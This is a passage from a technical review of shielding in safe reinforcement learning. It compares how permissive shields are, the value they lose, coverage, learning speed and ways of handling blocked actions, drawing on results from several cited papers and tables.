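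It also matters that the filter stays fixed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that a fixed shield and its environment together form another MDP, to which the usual convergence results apply. The online shield of Heck and colleagues changes after each episode, so these results do not cover it directly.

### Learning inside a safe strategy

*SOS* (2019) describes the two-step procedure used by Uppaal Stratego, a tool for designing controllers. The tool first replaces chance with an opponent and computes a safe multi-strategy for the resulting game. It then restores the probabilities and uses reinforcement learning to find a good policy within that multi-strategy. *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021) applies this procedure to controlling ponds that hold back rainwater.

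The multi-strategy includes safe actions that waste time. *CommonUppRoad* (2024), which uses the tool for autonomous vehicles, gives the example of a car that has to turn at an intersection. It can wait until the intersection is empty and then turn, but it can also drive straight on and turn back later. The learning step has to find the efficient option.

An engineer could instead train the agent without a shield and add the shield afterwards. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compared the two approaches on a cruise control task, in which a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. When they added the shield after training, they also tried several rules for choosing among the safe replacements:

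| Shield during training | Choice of replacement | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Random | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| No | To minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| No | To minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| No | The agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Yes | Not needed | 6,912 | – |

The shield, and therefore its value loss, is the same in every row. Yet the agents trained without it had costs at least 56% higher than the agent trained with it. They had learned to rely on moves that the shield then blocked. The rule with the fewest interventions also had the highest cost, so the number of interventions can be a poor predictor of performance.

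### Cells that are too large

For continuous quantities such as positions and speeds, a computer can rarely find the exact set of safe actions. Brorholt and colleagues divide the state space into a grid of equal cells and solve a safety game on the cells. This produces the most permissive shield for that grid, but because the shield treats all states in a cell alike, it blocks an action throughout a cell if the action is unsafe at even one corner.

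In an example from *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022), a walker must cover a distance of 1 before 1 unit of time has passed. A fast move covers at least 0.13 and takes at most 0.09, so eight fast moves are always enough, covering at least 1.04 in at most 0.72.

If distance and time are divided into cells of width 0.1, a fast move in the worst case takes the walker only one cell further in distance and uses one cell of time. Ten moves might then take all the time allowed, so the shield has no safe action to allow at the start. With cells of width 0.02, a fast move gains at least six cells of distance and uses at most five cells of time. Nine moves cover the 50 cells of distance and use at most 45 of the 50 cells of time. In Brorholt's comparison of four widths, 0.02 was the largest at which the shield allowed any action at the start.

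The method used to calculate where an action can lead can also make a shield more cautious. In another task, where a player has to keep a ball bouncing, Brorholt and colleagues tried a program that computes guaranteed bounds on the ball's movement. With a time step of 0.002, the bounds were so loose that the starting state counted as unsafe. Halving the time step produced a shield but took 41 hours. Their own method, which simulates the movement from a few sample points in each cell, took 19 minutes on the same grid. However, it can miss a dangerous outcome, and with a coarser grid and too few sample points it produced a shield that let the ball come to rest.

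Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, measured how a badly fitting grid can affect the reward. In one task, a satellite in a circular orbit must be steered past round obstacles to collect rewards at changing destinations. A grid over horizontal and vertical position fits circular paths badly, and the resulting shield blocked a wide area around the central obstacle where the satellite could safely orbit. A grid over angle and distance from the centre fitted much better and used 27,300 cells instead of 176,400.

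They made similar changes for the bouncing ball, with energy in place of height, and for a cart that has to balance a pole. The table shows the results over 1,000 runs for agents that learned in the original coordinates:

| Shield | Satellite (reward) | Bouncing ball (cost) | Cart and pole (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.123 | 39.897 | 0.007 |
| Original grid | 0.786 | 37.607 | 0.019 |
| Transformed grid | 1.499 | 36.593 | 0.001 |

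The better grid gave the better result in all three tasks. Neither shield in any pair contains the other, so comparing them as sets could not have predicted this.

The differences partly reflect how well the agents learned, so they don't measure value loss exactly. The unshielded satellite agent could have followed the same policy as the agent with the transformed shield and earned 1.499, but it earned only 1.123. The agent with the original grid's shield may also have failed to find the best policy available to it, so its shortfall of 0.713 may overstate the effect of the blocked actions.

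### Preparing for the worst

When Uppaal Stratego replaces chance with an opponent, the opponent can choose only outcomes with positive probability. If the specification allows no risk, the replacement loses nothing, because a safe policy has to guard against all of those outcomes anyway. A worst-case model can cause a loss when the opponent can do things that the real environment never does, or when the specification would have accepted some risk.

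*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a delivery-drone demonstration in which the shield treats a second drone as if it were trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent still earned about as much reward as an unshielded agent that had eventually learned to avoid collisions, so the pessimistic model had no visible effect on the final reward in this demonstration.

In the other demonstration, the wind pushes the drone off course with a probability of 5%. The shields limit the risk of hitting a building in the 20 steps after each action. With a limit of zero, the drone had to fly round a building. With limits of 3% and 5%, it could fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone, and it earned a higher final reward than with a limit of zero. The unshielded drone took the shortest path but also earned less than the drones with a small risk allowance,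 which suggests that crashes lost it more reward than the shorter path gained. If an operator would accept the extra risk, the difference between the shielded drones' rewards is a loss caused by the zero-risk requirement. Otherwise, the longer route may be the best safe one, and the shield would then cause no loss.

### Probabilities learned from data

A specification that accepts some risk requires a model with probabilities, and these usually come from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that the shield with announced risk budgets comes close to zero loss if the probabilities are exact. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues adapt this shield to uncertain probabilities. They sample each action many times and compute an interval that probably contains the true probability of each outcome. As in the method of Huynh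 and colleagues, a policy must be safe for every combination of probabilities within the intervals.

This can exclude a policy that is safe in reality. Suppose the limit on the crash probability is p, and the best safe policy appears to have a risk of p + δ when one assumes the worst. Suppose also that a more cautious policy has a risk of at most p − κ under the same assumption. The agent can then follow the cautious policy with probability w and the best policy otherwise. This mixture is acceptable if

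(1 − w)(p + δ) + w(p − κ) ≤ p, that is, w ≥ δ/(δ + κ)

If every policy's total reward is between −B and B, the value loss is at most 2B · δ/(δ + κ). Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a bound of this form for undiscounted rewards, with ηH in place of δ and an extra term for the error in computing the lowest achievable risk. Here η is the largest distance between the true probabilities of an action's outcomes and the probabilities that could be learned, and H is an upper bound on the average time until a run either violates the specification or becomes permanently safe.

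With δ = 0.01, the loss is at most B/3 when κ = 0.05 and at most B when κ = 0.01. When κ = 0, the bound is 2B, which gives no information because the difference can never be larger than that. The bound is also weak if the only available estimate of H is the paper's general formula, which grows exponentially with the number of states.

Under a zero-risk specification, κ is always zero because no policy can have a risk below zero, so the bound never helps. Mixing fails too, because a mixture that includes a slightly risky policy is itself slightly risky. All that matters is which outcomes are possible, so if these are known, errors in their probabilities cause no loss. Otherwise, samples alone cannot rule out a crash that has never occurred, and the shield may have to block the best action indefinitely. The paper therefore assumes a minimum probability for every possible outcome, so that enough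 samples can rule out the unseen ones.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of a streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the specification. With more samples, the reward rose towards that of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often allowed a high reward even with few samples, but it frequently broke the safety limit with small and medium samples. Reward from policies that break the limit does not count towards the best safe reward.

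An agent that learns its own estimate of the risk faces a similar choice between reward and safety. *ProSh* guarantees that the shielded policies include one as good as the best safe policy only if the agent's initial budget exceeds the limit on discounted cost by twice the largest estimation error. If the limit is 0.05, the largest error is 0.01 and the discount factor for costs is 0.9, the budget has to be 0.07, and the actual cost is then guaranteed only to be at most 0.07 + 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.17. Keeping the budget at 0.05 would make the policies safer but might exclude the best safe policy.

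### Choosing among maximal multi-strategies

Even with an exact model, a specification that accepts some risk may have many maximal multi-strategies and no greatest one. A designer who picks one without knowing the rewards may pick badly. Junges and colleagues reduce this problem by trying several multi-strategies in turn and letting a robot learn the lowest-cost policy within each. The robot initially knows only a lower and an upper limit on the cost of each action. After every round, the program computes the lowest cost any policy in the whole model could achieve, ignoring safety and using the lower limit for actions the robot has not tried. This is a lower bound on the cost of any safe policy. The procedure stops if the best cost so far is good enough for the task or equal to this bound.

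The results show how much the choice can matter. In the table, the model sizes are numbers of states, and the times are the total spent computing multi-strategies up to that round:

| Model | Round | Best cost found | Lower bound | True optimum | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer (823) | 1 | 113.3 | 0.3 | 54.5 | 5 s |
| Explorer (823) | 2 | 74.9 | 0.3 | 54.5 | 26 s |
| Explorer (823) | 3 | 57.3 | 0.3 | 54.5 | 105 s |
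| Explorer (1,495) | 1 | 163.1 | 0.42 | 72.9 | 15 s |
| Explorer (1,495) | 7 | 78.2 | 0.42 | 72.9 | 1,319 s |
| Robot and janitor (625) | 1 | 88.6 | 84 | 88.6 | 813 s |
| Line-following machine (455) | 1 | 717.1 | 715.4 | 716.0 | 41 s |
| Line-following machine (455) | 13 | 716.5 | 715.9 | 716.0 | 306 s |

The explorer must cross a grid while staying in contact with its base over unreliable channels. In both explorer models, the first multi-strategy was maximal, but the best policy it allowed had more than double the optimal cost. A maximal multi-strategy can therefore still lose a lot of value. For the other two machines, the first multi-strategy already contained a policy that was optimal or within about 0.2% of optimal.

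The lower bound does not always help much in deciding when to stop. An explorer that never contacts its base saves a lot of energy, so the bound, set by the unsafe policy that uses the least energy, is only 0.3. After three rounds the smaller explorer was within about 5% of the optimum, but the procedure could not show this. For the robot avoiding a janitor, the procedure found an optimal policy in the first round but could not confirm that it was optimal, because the lower bound was still 84. Junges and colleagues suggest tightening the bound by taking safety into account when computing it.

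### Filters that are only nearly maximal

Most of the theorem about perfect filters still holds if the filter is too strict. Suppose the filter never changes and keeps the agent in a safe set Ω that is smaller than Ω*. Replacing Ω* with Ω in the proof shows that the agent remains safe and that a suitable algorithm still converges to the best policy the filter allows. But this policy may earn less reward than the best safe policy, and the theorem does not bound the difference.

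A shield that is slightly too strict can keep the agent from earning any reward. Suppose a robot 50 cm wide earns its only reward in a room behind an 80 cm doorway. If the shield adds a safety margin of 10 cm on each side, the robot still fits through. With 20 cm on each side, it no longer fits and earns nothing, even though the extra blocked floor may be a tiny part of the building. A shield that is too lax, by contrast, no longer guarantees safe training.

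The experiments by Oh and colleagues use approximate filters of this kind, because exact methods do not work beyond about six continuous dimensions and their simulated car has at least 40. The car either drives to a goal between four pillars or follows a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. A neural network learned an emergency policy and an estimate of how safe each situation is. One filter accepts an action if the estimate is high enough. The other simulates the action followed by the emergency policy, and accepts the action if the car stops within 100 steps. This second filter is safe because of the simulation, but it also blocks actions after which only a better emergency policy could save the car.

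Over five training runs on each task, the simulation filter had no violations, and the estimate filter had some, but fewer than the two methods without a filter. On the goal task, both filtered agents earned about as much reward as an ordinary agent whose episodes ended when it crashed. On the circle task, the agent with the simulation filter earned clearly more than all the others.

These results show that an approximate filter need not hold an agent back, but they do not establish that the value loss is zero, because nobody knows the best safe reward for these tasks and the agents without a filter may also have fallen short of it. On the circle task, the agent behind the estimate filter must have fallen short, since the other filtered agent earned more without any violations in training. The cause could be blocked actions or incomplete learning. Oh and colleagues also tried several thresholds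 for the estimate filter on each task and kept the one with the highest reward and the fewest violations. This partly fitted the filter's permissiveness to the rewards, an advantage that the theorem does not assume.

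## Does a freer shield help the agent explore and learn?

A shield with no value loss leaves the best safe policy available, but the agent still has to find that policy by trial and error. Blocking fatal or useless actions can shorten the search, but blocking an action that the agent needs to reach the rewards can lengthen the search or make it fail. A freer shield weakens both effects, so whether it helps depends on which additional actions it allows.

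### Fewer actions to try

Q-learning, one of the simplest learning algorithms, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for every state and action. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of the correction. The table contains no information about an action until the agent has tried it. If the agent must try each action m times in each state to average out chance, it needs at least m steps for every state-action pair. With m = 100, the grid with the pit takes at least 1,700 steps without a shield and 1,400 with the table of 14 allowed actions.

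The maximum in this formula must also exclude blocked actions. Suppose every step carries a penalty of one and all entries start at zero. A blocked action's entry stays at zero, so if the maximum includes it, every next state appears to lead to no further penalty. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) restricts both the choice of action and the maximum to allowed actions. The simulated aircraft has about 10,000 states and 20 combinations of throttle and angle of attack. The shield allows between 1 and 20 of these combinations, with fewer near the limits for heat, load and speed. The learned policy returned the aircraft to its cruising condition without breaking a limit, but the paper reports no run without the shield or with a looser one, so it does not measure how much the shield speeds up learning.

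The number of pairs gives only a minimum, because the learner also has to reach each state. Suppose an untrained robot in a corridor ten steps long chooses at random between two actions at each step, one of which moves it forward. If the other action is fatal and starts a new episode, the robot completes the corridor in one episode out of 1,024, and its first success takes 2,046 steps on average. If the other action only leaves the robot where it is, the first success takes 20 steps on average. A shield that blocks the second action everywhere reduces both averages to 10 steps. The shield blocks half of the actions in either case, but it speeds up the first success about 200-fold when the blocked action is fatal and only twofold when it isn't.

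The second action might also take the robot safely back to the start. The robot then needs 2,046 steps again, but a safety shield with minimum interference has to allow the action because it is safe. Learning can therefore be slow under the most permissive safe shield.

A shield can also make it harder for the agent to succeed for the first time by blocking a short, dangerous route and leaving a long, safe one. This happened in the lava tasks of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

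### Coverage

Coverage is the share of safe states that the agent can still reach. Let reach(θ) be the set of states that an agent can get to from the start behind a shield θ, and let θ* be the greatest safe strategy. Then

coverage(θ) = |reach(θ)| / |reach(θ*)|

The grid's table of allowed actions has a coverage of 5/5. Removing "south" in the top-middle cell lowers it to 4/5, because the robot can no longer reach the bottom-middle cell. Removing "west" at the charger keeps it at 5/5. The shield that allows only "stay" has a coverage of 1/5.

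In the example with rooms L and R, shield A closes room R and so has a coverage of 2/3, while shield B has a coverage of 1. Coverage therefore favours B, the shield that lets the agent earn 10. Of the counts and penalties in that comparison, only the intervention count favoured B, and only for an agent that was already heading for the 10.

Coverage is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on where episodes start. A robot that cannot leave the charger can still see every cell over many episodes, but not in a single long run. Rastgoftar's aircraft starts each episode where the last one ended, unless it broke a physical limit, so that it also practises long recoveries. Coverage also counts a state as reachable even if the agent will almost never get there. In the corridor where the second action leads back to the start, coverage is complete with or without that action, but a robot that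 acts at random for 500 steps will probably not see the far end unless the shield blocks that action.

One can instead count the states that an agent visits at least m times during training. This count, the achieved coverage, depends on the shield, the learning algorithm and the training budget. A stricter shield can raise achieved coverage while lowering the share of states that are reachable.

### When rewards are rare

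Shields should help most when a random agent seldom reaches a reward. Carr, Jansen and colleagues tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* on six grid tasks with rare rewards, where the agent cannot see the full state. Their shield keeps a list of all the states the agent might be in, given what it has seen and done. It allows an action only if, from every list that could result, some policy can still avoid all bad states and reach the goal with probability 1.

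This shield blocks dead ends as well as accidents. Carr and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model that splits into three regions. The first is harmless but has no way to the goal, the second always leads to the goal, and the third carries a small risk of an accident. A random agent enters the second region in only a third of its episodes. If it finds a shorter path to a reward in the third region, it may prefer that region for a long time before it has an accident and learns to avoid it. With the shield, the agent enters the second region in every episode.

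They trained agents with five deep learning algorithms and examined one, REINFORCE, most closely, over 5,000 episodes per task. The shield generally sped up learning, but the amount varied widely between tasks. In a task with obstacles, a random agent crashed after about 12 steps on average without the shield. With the shield, it could not crash and took about 47 steps to reach the goal. The shielded learner also improved much faster. In a task called Evade, where the agent has to get past a moving robot, the shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the goal from about 1% to 8%, and the learner hardly benefited.

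The Evade shield was also the more permissive of the two in practice. It often restricted nothing, and when it did block an action, there was usually an equally good alternative. The blocked actions had only a very low probability of leading to a collision, so the unshielded agent rarely collided after trying them. Comparing these two tasks does not show that strict shields help more, because a shield blocks more in a dangerous task, where there is more to block, and the effect of its strictness can't be separated from that of the task.

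The benefit also depended on how hard the task was. When Carr and colleagues let the agent see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks even without a shield. With more frequent rewards, agents learned faster at first but could end up with worse results than under the original rewards. Averaged over the six tasks, the shielded agent did better than the unshielded one under each of these conditions.

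### Stricter shields that learn faster

A designer can speed up learning further by blocking actions that are safe but useless. In *Safety through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) call an action "permissible" unless it is known to rule out the best result. Their shield blocks every "non-permissible" action as well as every unsafe one, so this is close to the opposite of permissiveness, despite the similar name.

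The rules are short. When a pole on a cart has tipped more than three degrees and is still falling, the shield blocks the push that would make it fall faster. When a car is more than halfway from the centre of the road to the edge, the shield blocks steering further outwards. In the game Flappy Bird, the bird has to flap when it is below the next gap and may not flap when it is above it. Politowicz and colleagues compared learners with these shields to the same algorithms without them:

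| Task | With the shield | Without a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | Best policy after 200 episodes | Not found after 500 episodes |
| Keeping a car in its lane | Converged after 40 episodes | Took far longer |
| Flappy Bird | Average reward of 200 after 1,550 episodes | The same after 1,750 episodes |

The small difference in Flappy Bird still saved more than 20 hours of computing. These results show that a less permissive shield can be much better for learning than no shield, at least if the designer knows which actions are useless. Politowicz and colleagues state that their shields satisfy minimal interference, but the shields also block safe actions, so they don't meet Alshiekh and colleagues' definition. Blocking safe actions can become a problem if the rewards change. For example, a rule that keeps the bird level with the gap would hinder the agent if the game gave points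 for flying loops.

Other experiments compare several degrees of strictness on the same task. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent to cross a slippery cliff beside lava, where it slid sideways with a probability of 0.1. One shield allowed actions with a risk of up to 1%, and another allowed up to 0.1%, which kept the agent further from the edge. Over five runs each, both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and seldom fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in. Having a shield therefore mattered more than the tenfold difference in permitted risk. They did not relate the results to how many actions or states each shield left available.

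A shield can raise an agent's rewards early in training without helping it learn faster. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent played the game Snake behind a shield that looked 15 steps ahead. The agent chose a random move 60% of the time and lost 100 points whenever it lost the game. Its rewards were high from the first episodes, before it could have learned much, because the shield was preventing losses. Measuring learning requires testing the policy at intervals with the random moves switched off and comparing it with the best policy that the shield allows.

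### When the shield learns too

If the shield's designer does not know the model's probabilities, the agent's exploration also affects the shield. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the program is given the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. It counts outcomes while the agent learns and recomputes the shield, by default after every 1,000 episodes. The interval for an action's risk narrows as the agent tries that action more often.

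A cautious shield of this kind can get stuck allowing only the actions it allowed first. At the start, the intervals are so wide that no action looks safe enough, so the shield allows only those that look least dangerous. As the agent tries these, their intervals narrow and they look safer still. An untried action keeps its wide interval and stays blocked even if it is safe, because the shield treats an action with too little data like one known to be risky.

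The paper's remedy is to let the agent's random exploratory moves, about 5% of all steps, ignore the shield, so safety is no longer guaranteed during training. When these moves had to obey the shield, the agent usually stopped trying new actions once the shield found one acceptable route. This kept the agent from finding a better route on two of the five tasks, but on some others the first route was already good enough.

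In the "antlion" task, an ant has to get around a predator to a goal on the other side. A map of visits over 10,000 episodes shows that agents behind the two cautious adaptive shields reached the goal along a few narrow paths. Agents with no shield, or with a shield that used the true probabilities, explored more freely around their routes. A third adaptive shield, which used single estimates instead of intervals, almost never let the ant leave the area around the start.

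Caution did not always make the final policy safer, either. In an aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early on and flew it often. The shield therefore rated that route as relatively safe and later forced the agent to keep to it, although a safer one may have existed.

One set of experiments comes close to varying permissiveness alone. The shield checks whether the agent can stay safe for the next h steps, and the program ran with ten values of h while keeping the other settings fixed. If the model is known, raising h can only disqualify more actions, so a short horizon generally means a freer shield. (The fallback rule allows exceptions.) Each entry in the table gives the final policy's reward and then its probability of an unsafe episode, averaged over 100 runs:

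| Task | h = 6 | h = 25 | h = 75 | h = 100 | h = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antlion | 6.42; 3.1% | 5.71; 4.2% | 4.39; 4.4% | 5.27; 4.4% | 5.33; 3.1% |
| Sinkholes | 48.50; 3.3% | 56.31; 3.7% | 56.35; 3.7% | 57.05; 3.7% | 57.18; 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 9.57; 40.1% | 9.57; 40.1% | 9.57; 40.1% | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% |
| Gravity | 24.61; 47.1% | 22.16; 21.5% | 13.55; 6.9% | 8.27; 4.0% | 1.24; 1.5% |

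In the gravity task, where the agent collects checkpoints near a gravity well, the freest shield led to the highest reward. But almost half of its episodes ended badly, so much of the extra reward came from extra risk. In the crossroads task, the agent chose a dangerous road with a higher reward over a safe one until the shield's horizon reached 100 steps. Only in the sinkholes and antlion tasks were the compared policies similarly safe. In the sinkholes task, the freest shield led to the lowest reward. In the antlion task, the reward was highest with the freest shield and lowest with a horizon of 75 steps. Even in this small set of tasks, a freer shield neither consistently helped nor consistently hurt the agent.

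How often the shield changes also affects the agent's reward. After each update, the agent in effect faces a different environment, and on some tasks its reward dropped for a while. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 lowered the final reward from 6.06 to −10.74 in the antlion task and from 12.92 to −2.32 in the gravity task, but raised it from 57.93 to 78.71 in the sinkholes task.

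### What happens to a blocked action

An agent can learn differently under two shields that allow exactly the same actions, depending on how the shields handle blocked actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three methods. Masking works like a pre-shield, while replacement and projection are forms of post-shield. Replacement substitutes a safe action chosen at random or by a fixed emergency controller, and projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose.

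Suppose that at the start of the grid, the robot's policy chooses north with probability 0.3, stay with 0.1 and east, which the shield blocks, with 0.6. The method then determines how often the robot takes each safe action:

| Method | North | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 75% | 25% |
| Replacement at random | 60% | 40% |
| Replacement by "stay" | 30% | 70% |

Masking preserves the robot's three-to-one preference for north. Random replacement makes it explore more evenly. Always substituting "stay" keeps it in the start cell most of the time, so it learns less about the rest of the grid. Alshiekh and colleagues instead had the agent rank several actions, so the shield could execute the highest-ranked safe one.

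Projection needs a measure of distance between actions and suits continuous actions. If an agent proposes vehicle speeds spread evenly between 0 and 10 metres per second and the shield allows at most 5, projection changes half of the proposals to exactly 5, so the agent tries that speed far more often than any other. Krasowski and colleagues also found that projection to the boundary often left fewer safe actions at the next step. A few unsafe proposals in a row could leave the agent with hardly any choice.

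After a replacement or projection, the designer also has to decide what the learning algorithm records. If the robot proposed "east" and the shield executed "stay", the program can credit the reward to "east", credit it to "east" with a penalty deducted, credit it to "stay", or record both the penalised proposal and the executed action. If it credits "east", that entry in the table stands for whatever the shield does when the robot proposes "east". Oh and colleagues proved that this does not harm the final result when the filter is fixed and perfect. It can still waste time, because the robot may try several proposals that all lead to the same move.

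Penalizing the agent for triggering the shield does not change which safe policy is best, as long as the shield passes on safe proposals unchanged. The agent can avoid the penalty by proposing the shield's substitute action itself. But during training, the penalty may discourage the agent from going near dangerous places, where its random moves are more likely to trigger the shield. This could slow learning if the only reward lies behind a narrow doorway.

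Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and hovering a drone in gusts of wind, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Every method used the same set of safe states. On the drone task, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking. Replacement and projection both worked best with an added penalty, and on average these agents outperformed those without a shield. Crediting the executed action helped with projection but did harm with replacement, probably because replacement often executes an action the agent would hardly ever have chosen, and some algorithms assume that their data come from the agent's own policy.

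Politowicz and colleagues reached a different conclusion about credit. They tested a shield based on the method of Alshiekh and colleagues and attributed its poor performance partly to crediting rewards to the proposed action. But that shield also blocked different actions than their own shield did, and on the driving task it had only five steering actions instead of a continuous range. Krasowski and colleagues changed only the credit rule, so their result is better evidence about its effect.

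Their comparison is less fair to masking because, for continuous actions, their mask could only use a box with the same centre as the full range of actions. Such a box may leave out many safe actions, so the masked agents had less freedom than the others. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction with three masks for more general convex shapes.

The simplest, the ray mask, shrinks the whole range of actions towards the centre c of the allowed set:

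executed action = c + (λ_allowed / λ_all) · (a − c)

Here a is the agent's choice, and the two λ are the distances from c to the edges of the allowed set and the full range, measured in the direction of a. For the vehicle with speeds up to 10 and a limit of 5, the centre is 2.5. The mask turns a choice of 10 into 5 and a choice of 6.25 into 3.75, whereas projection would turn both into 5. The mask therefore spreads the agent's choices over the whole allowed range. It also changes choices that were already safe, such as turning 4 into 3, so its intervention rate would be close to 100% and would not measure how much the agent is allowed to do.

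The second mask describes the allowed set by a fixed number of directions, and the agent chooses how far to go along each. The third keeps the agent's original probabilities inside the allowed set and sets them to zero outside. This is the closest of the three to masking a list of actions, but it requires slow random sampling. On four simulated tasks, agents with any of the three masks learned faster and ended with higher rewards than an agent without one. The unmasked agent could have chosen all the same actions, so its lower final reward must come from worse learning.

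Stolz and colleagues also cite experiments by Huang and Ontañón on strategy games, in which masking invalid moves made training more efficient than penalizing them and scaled better as the number of actions grew. This is compatible with the benefit of penalties for the drone, because the drone's shield imposed a penalty in addition to blocking the action, whereas in the games the penalty replaced blocking.

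The choice between masking and a post-shield often depends on convenience. Pranger and Könighofer note that masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, while a post-shield works with any algorithm but may bias what the agent learns.

### Depending on the shield

An agent that never experiences the consequences of a blocked action may not learn to avoid it. In Politowicz and colleagues' driving task, the agent with the older type of shield often let the car drift very close to the edge, apparently relying on the shield to correct it. Krasowski and colleagues point out that an unshielded agent can sometimes learn more about how its environment works, because it also tries unsafe actions.

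Carr and colleagues measured this dependence by removing the shield after 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or by applying it with a gradually falling probability. The table shows the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks:

| Training over 5,000 episodes | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
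| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

When the shield was removed gradually, the agent's reward stayed close to that of the agent that kept its shield. A designer can therefore start with a strict shield to get the agent to its first rewards and then loosen it, if a few violations are acceptable. Any measure of the shield's permissiveness would then have to be a function of time.

### Do any of the measures predict learning?

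The most direct evidence comes from Krasowski and colleagues, who report that a lower intervention rate often came with a higher reward. But the agents all had the same set of safe states, so the low rates did not come from freer shields. A drone that has learned to hover stays near its balance point, where few actions are dangerous, so both the low rate and the high reward may result from successful learning. The figures for masking also can't be compared with the others, because they measure the volume of allowed actions instead of how often the shield intervened. In Brorholt and colleagues' cruise control experiment, the replacement rule with the fewest interventions had the highest cost.

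None of these experiments compares the speed of learning with measures of the shield itself, such as penalties, action counts and coverage. The test with ten horizons changes the shield's freedom, but it also changes the accepted risk and the data from which the program computes the next shield.

A direct test could use a small model with a zero-risk specification, so that no agent can gain reward by taking more risk. Researchers would create many shields by removing safe actions from the greatest safe strategy, choosing the removals so that the measures rank the shields differently. For example, one shield might lack the only action that leads into a room, and another might lack twenty actions that have equally good substitutes. Because the model is small, they could compute the exact best reward possible under each shield. They could then study the shields with no value loss separately,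 since any differences among those must come from learning.

Researchers would have to use the same learning algorithm, training budget and treatment of blocked actions for every shield, and do enough runs to average out luck. For each shield, they would record how many steps the agent needs to get within, say, 5% of the best reward, and how many safe states it visits often enough to learn about them. They could then calculate how closely each measure of permissiveness correlates with these results.

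They should also repeat the test with the same shields but the rewards in different places. The penalties, counts and coverage would stay the same, but the learning times would change, and how much they vary would show how well any measure that ignores rewards can predict learning. A promising measure that includes rewards is the average time a random agent behind the shield takes to reach its first reward. It distinguishes between the corridors, which the share of blocked actions does not, and it fits the contrast between the obstacle task and Evade, although two tasks are too few to establish a correlation.
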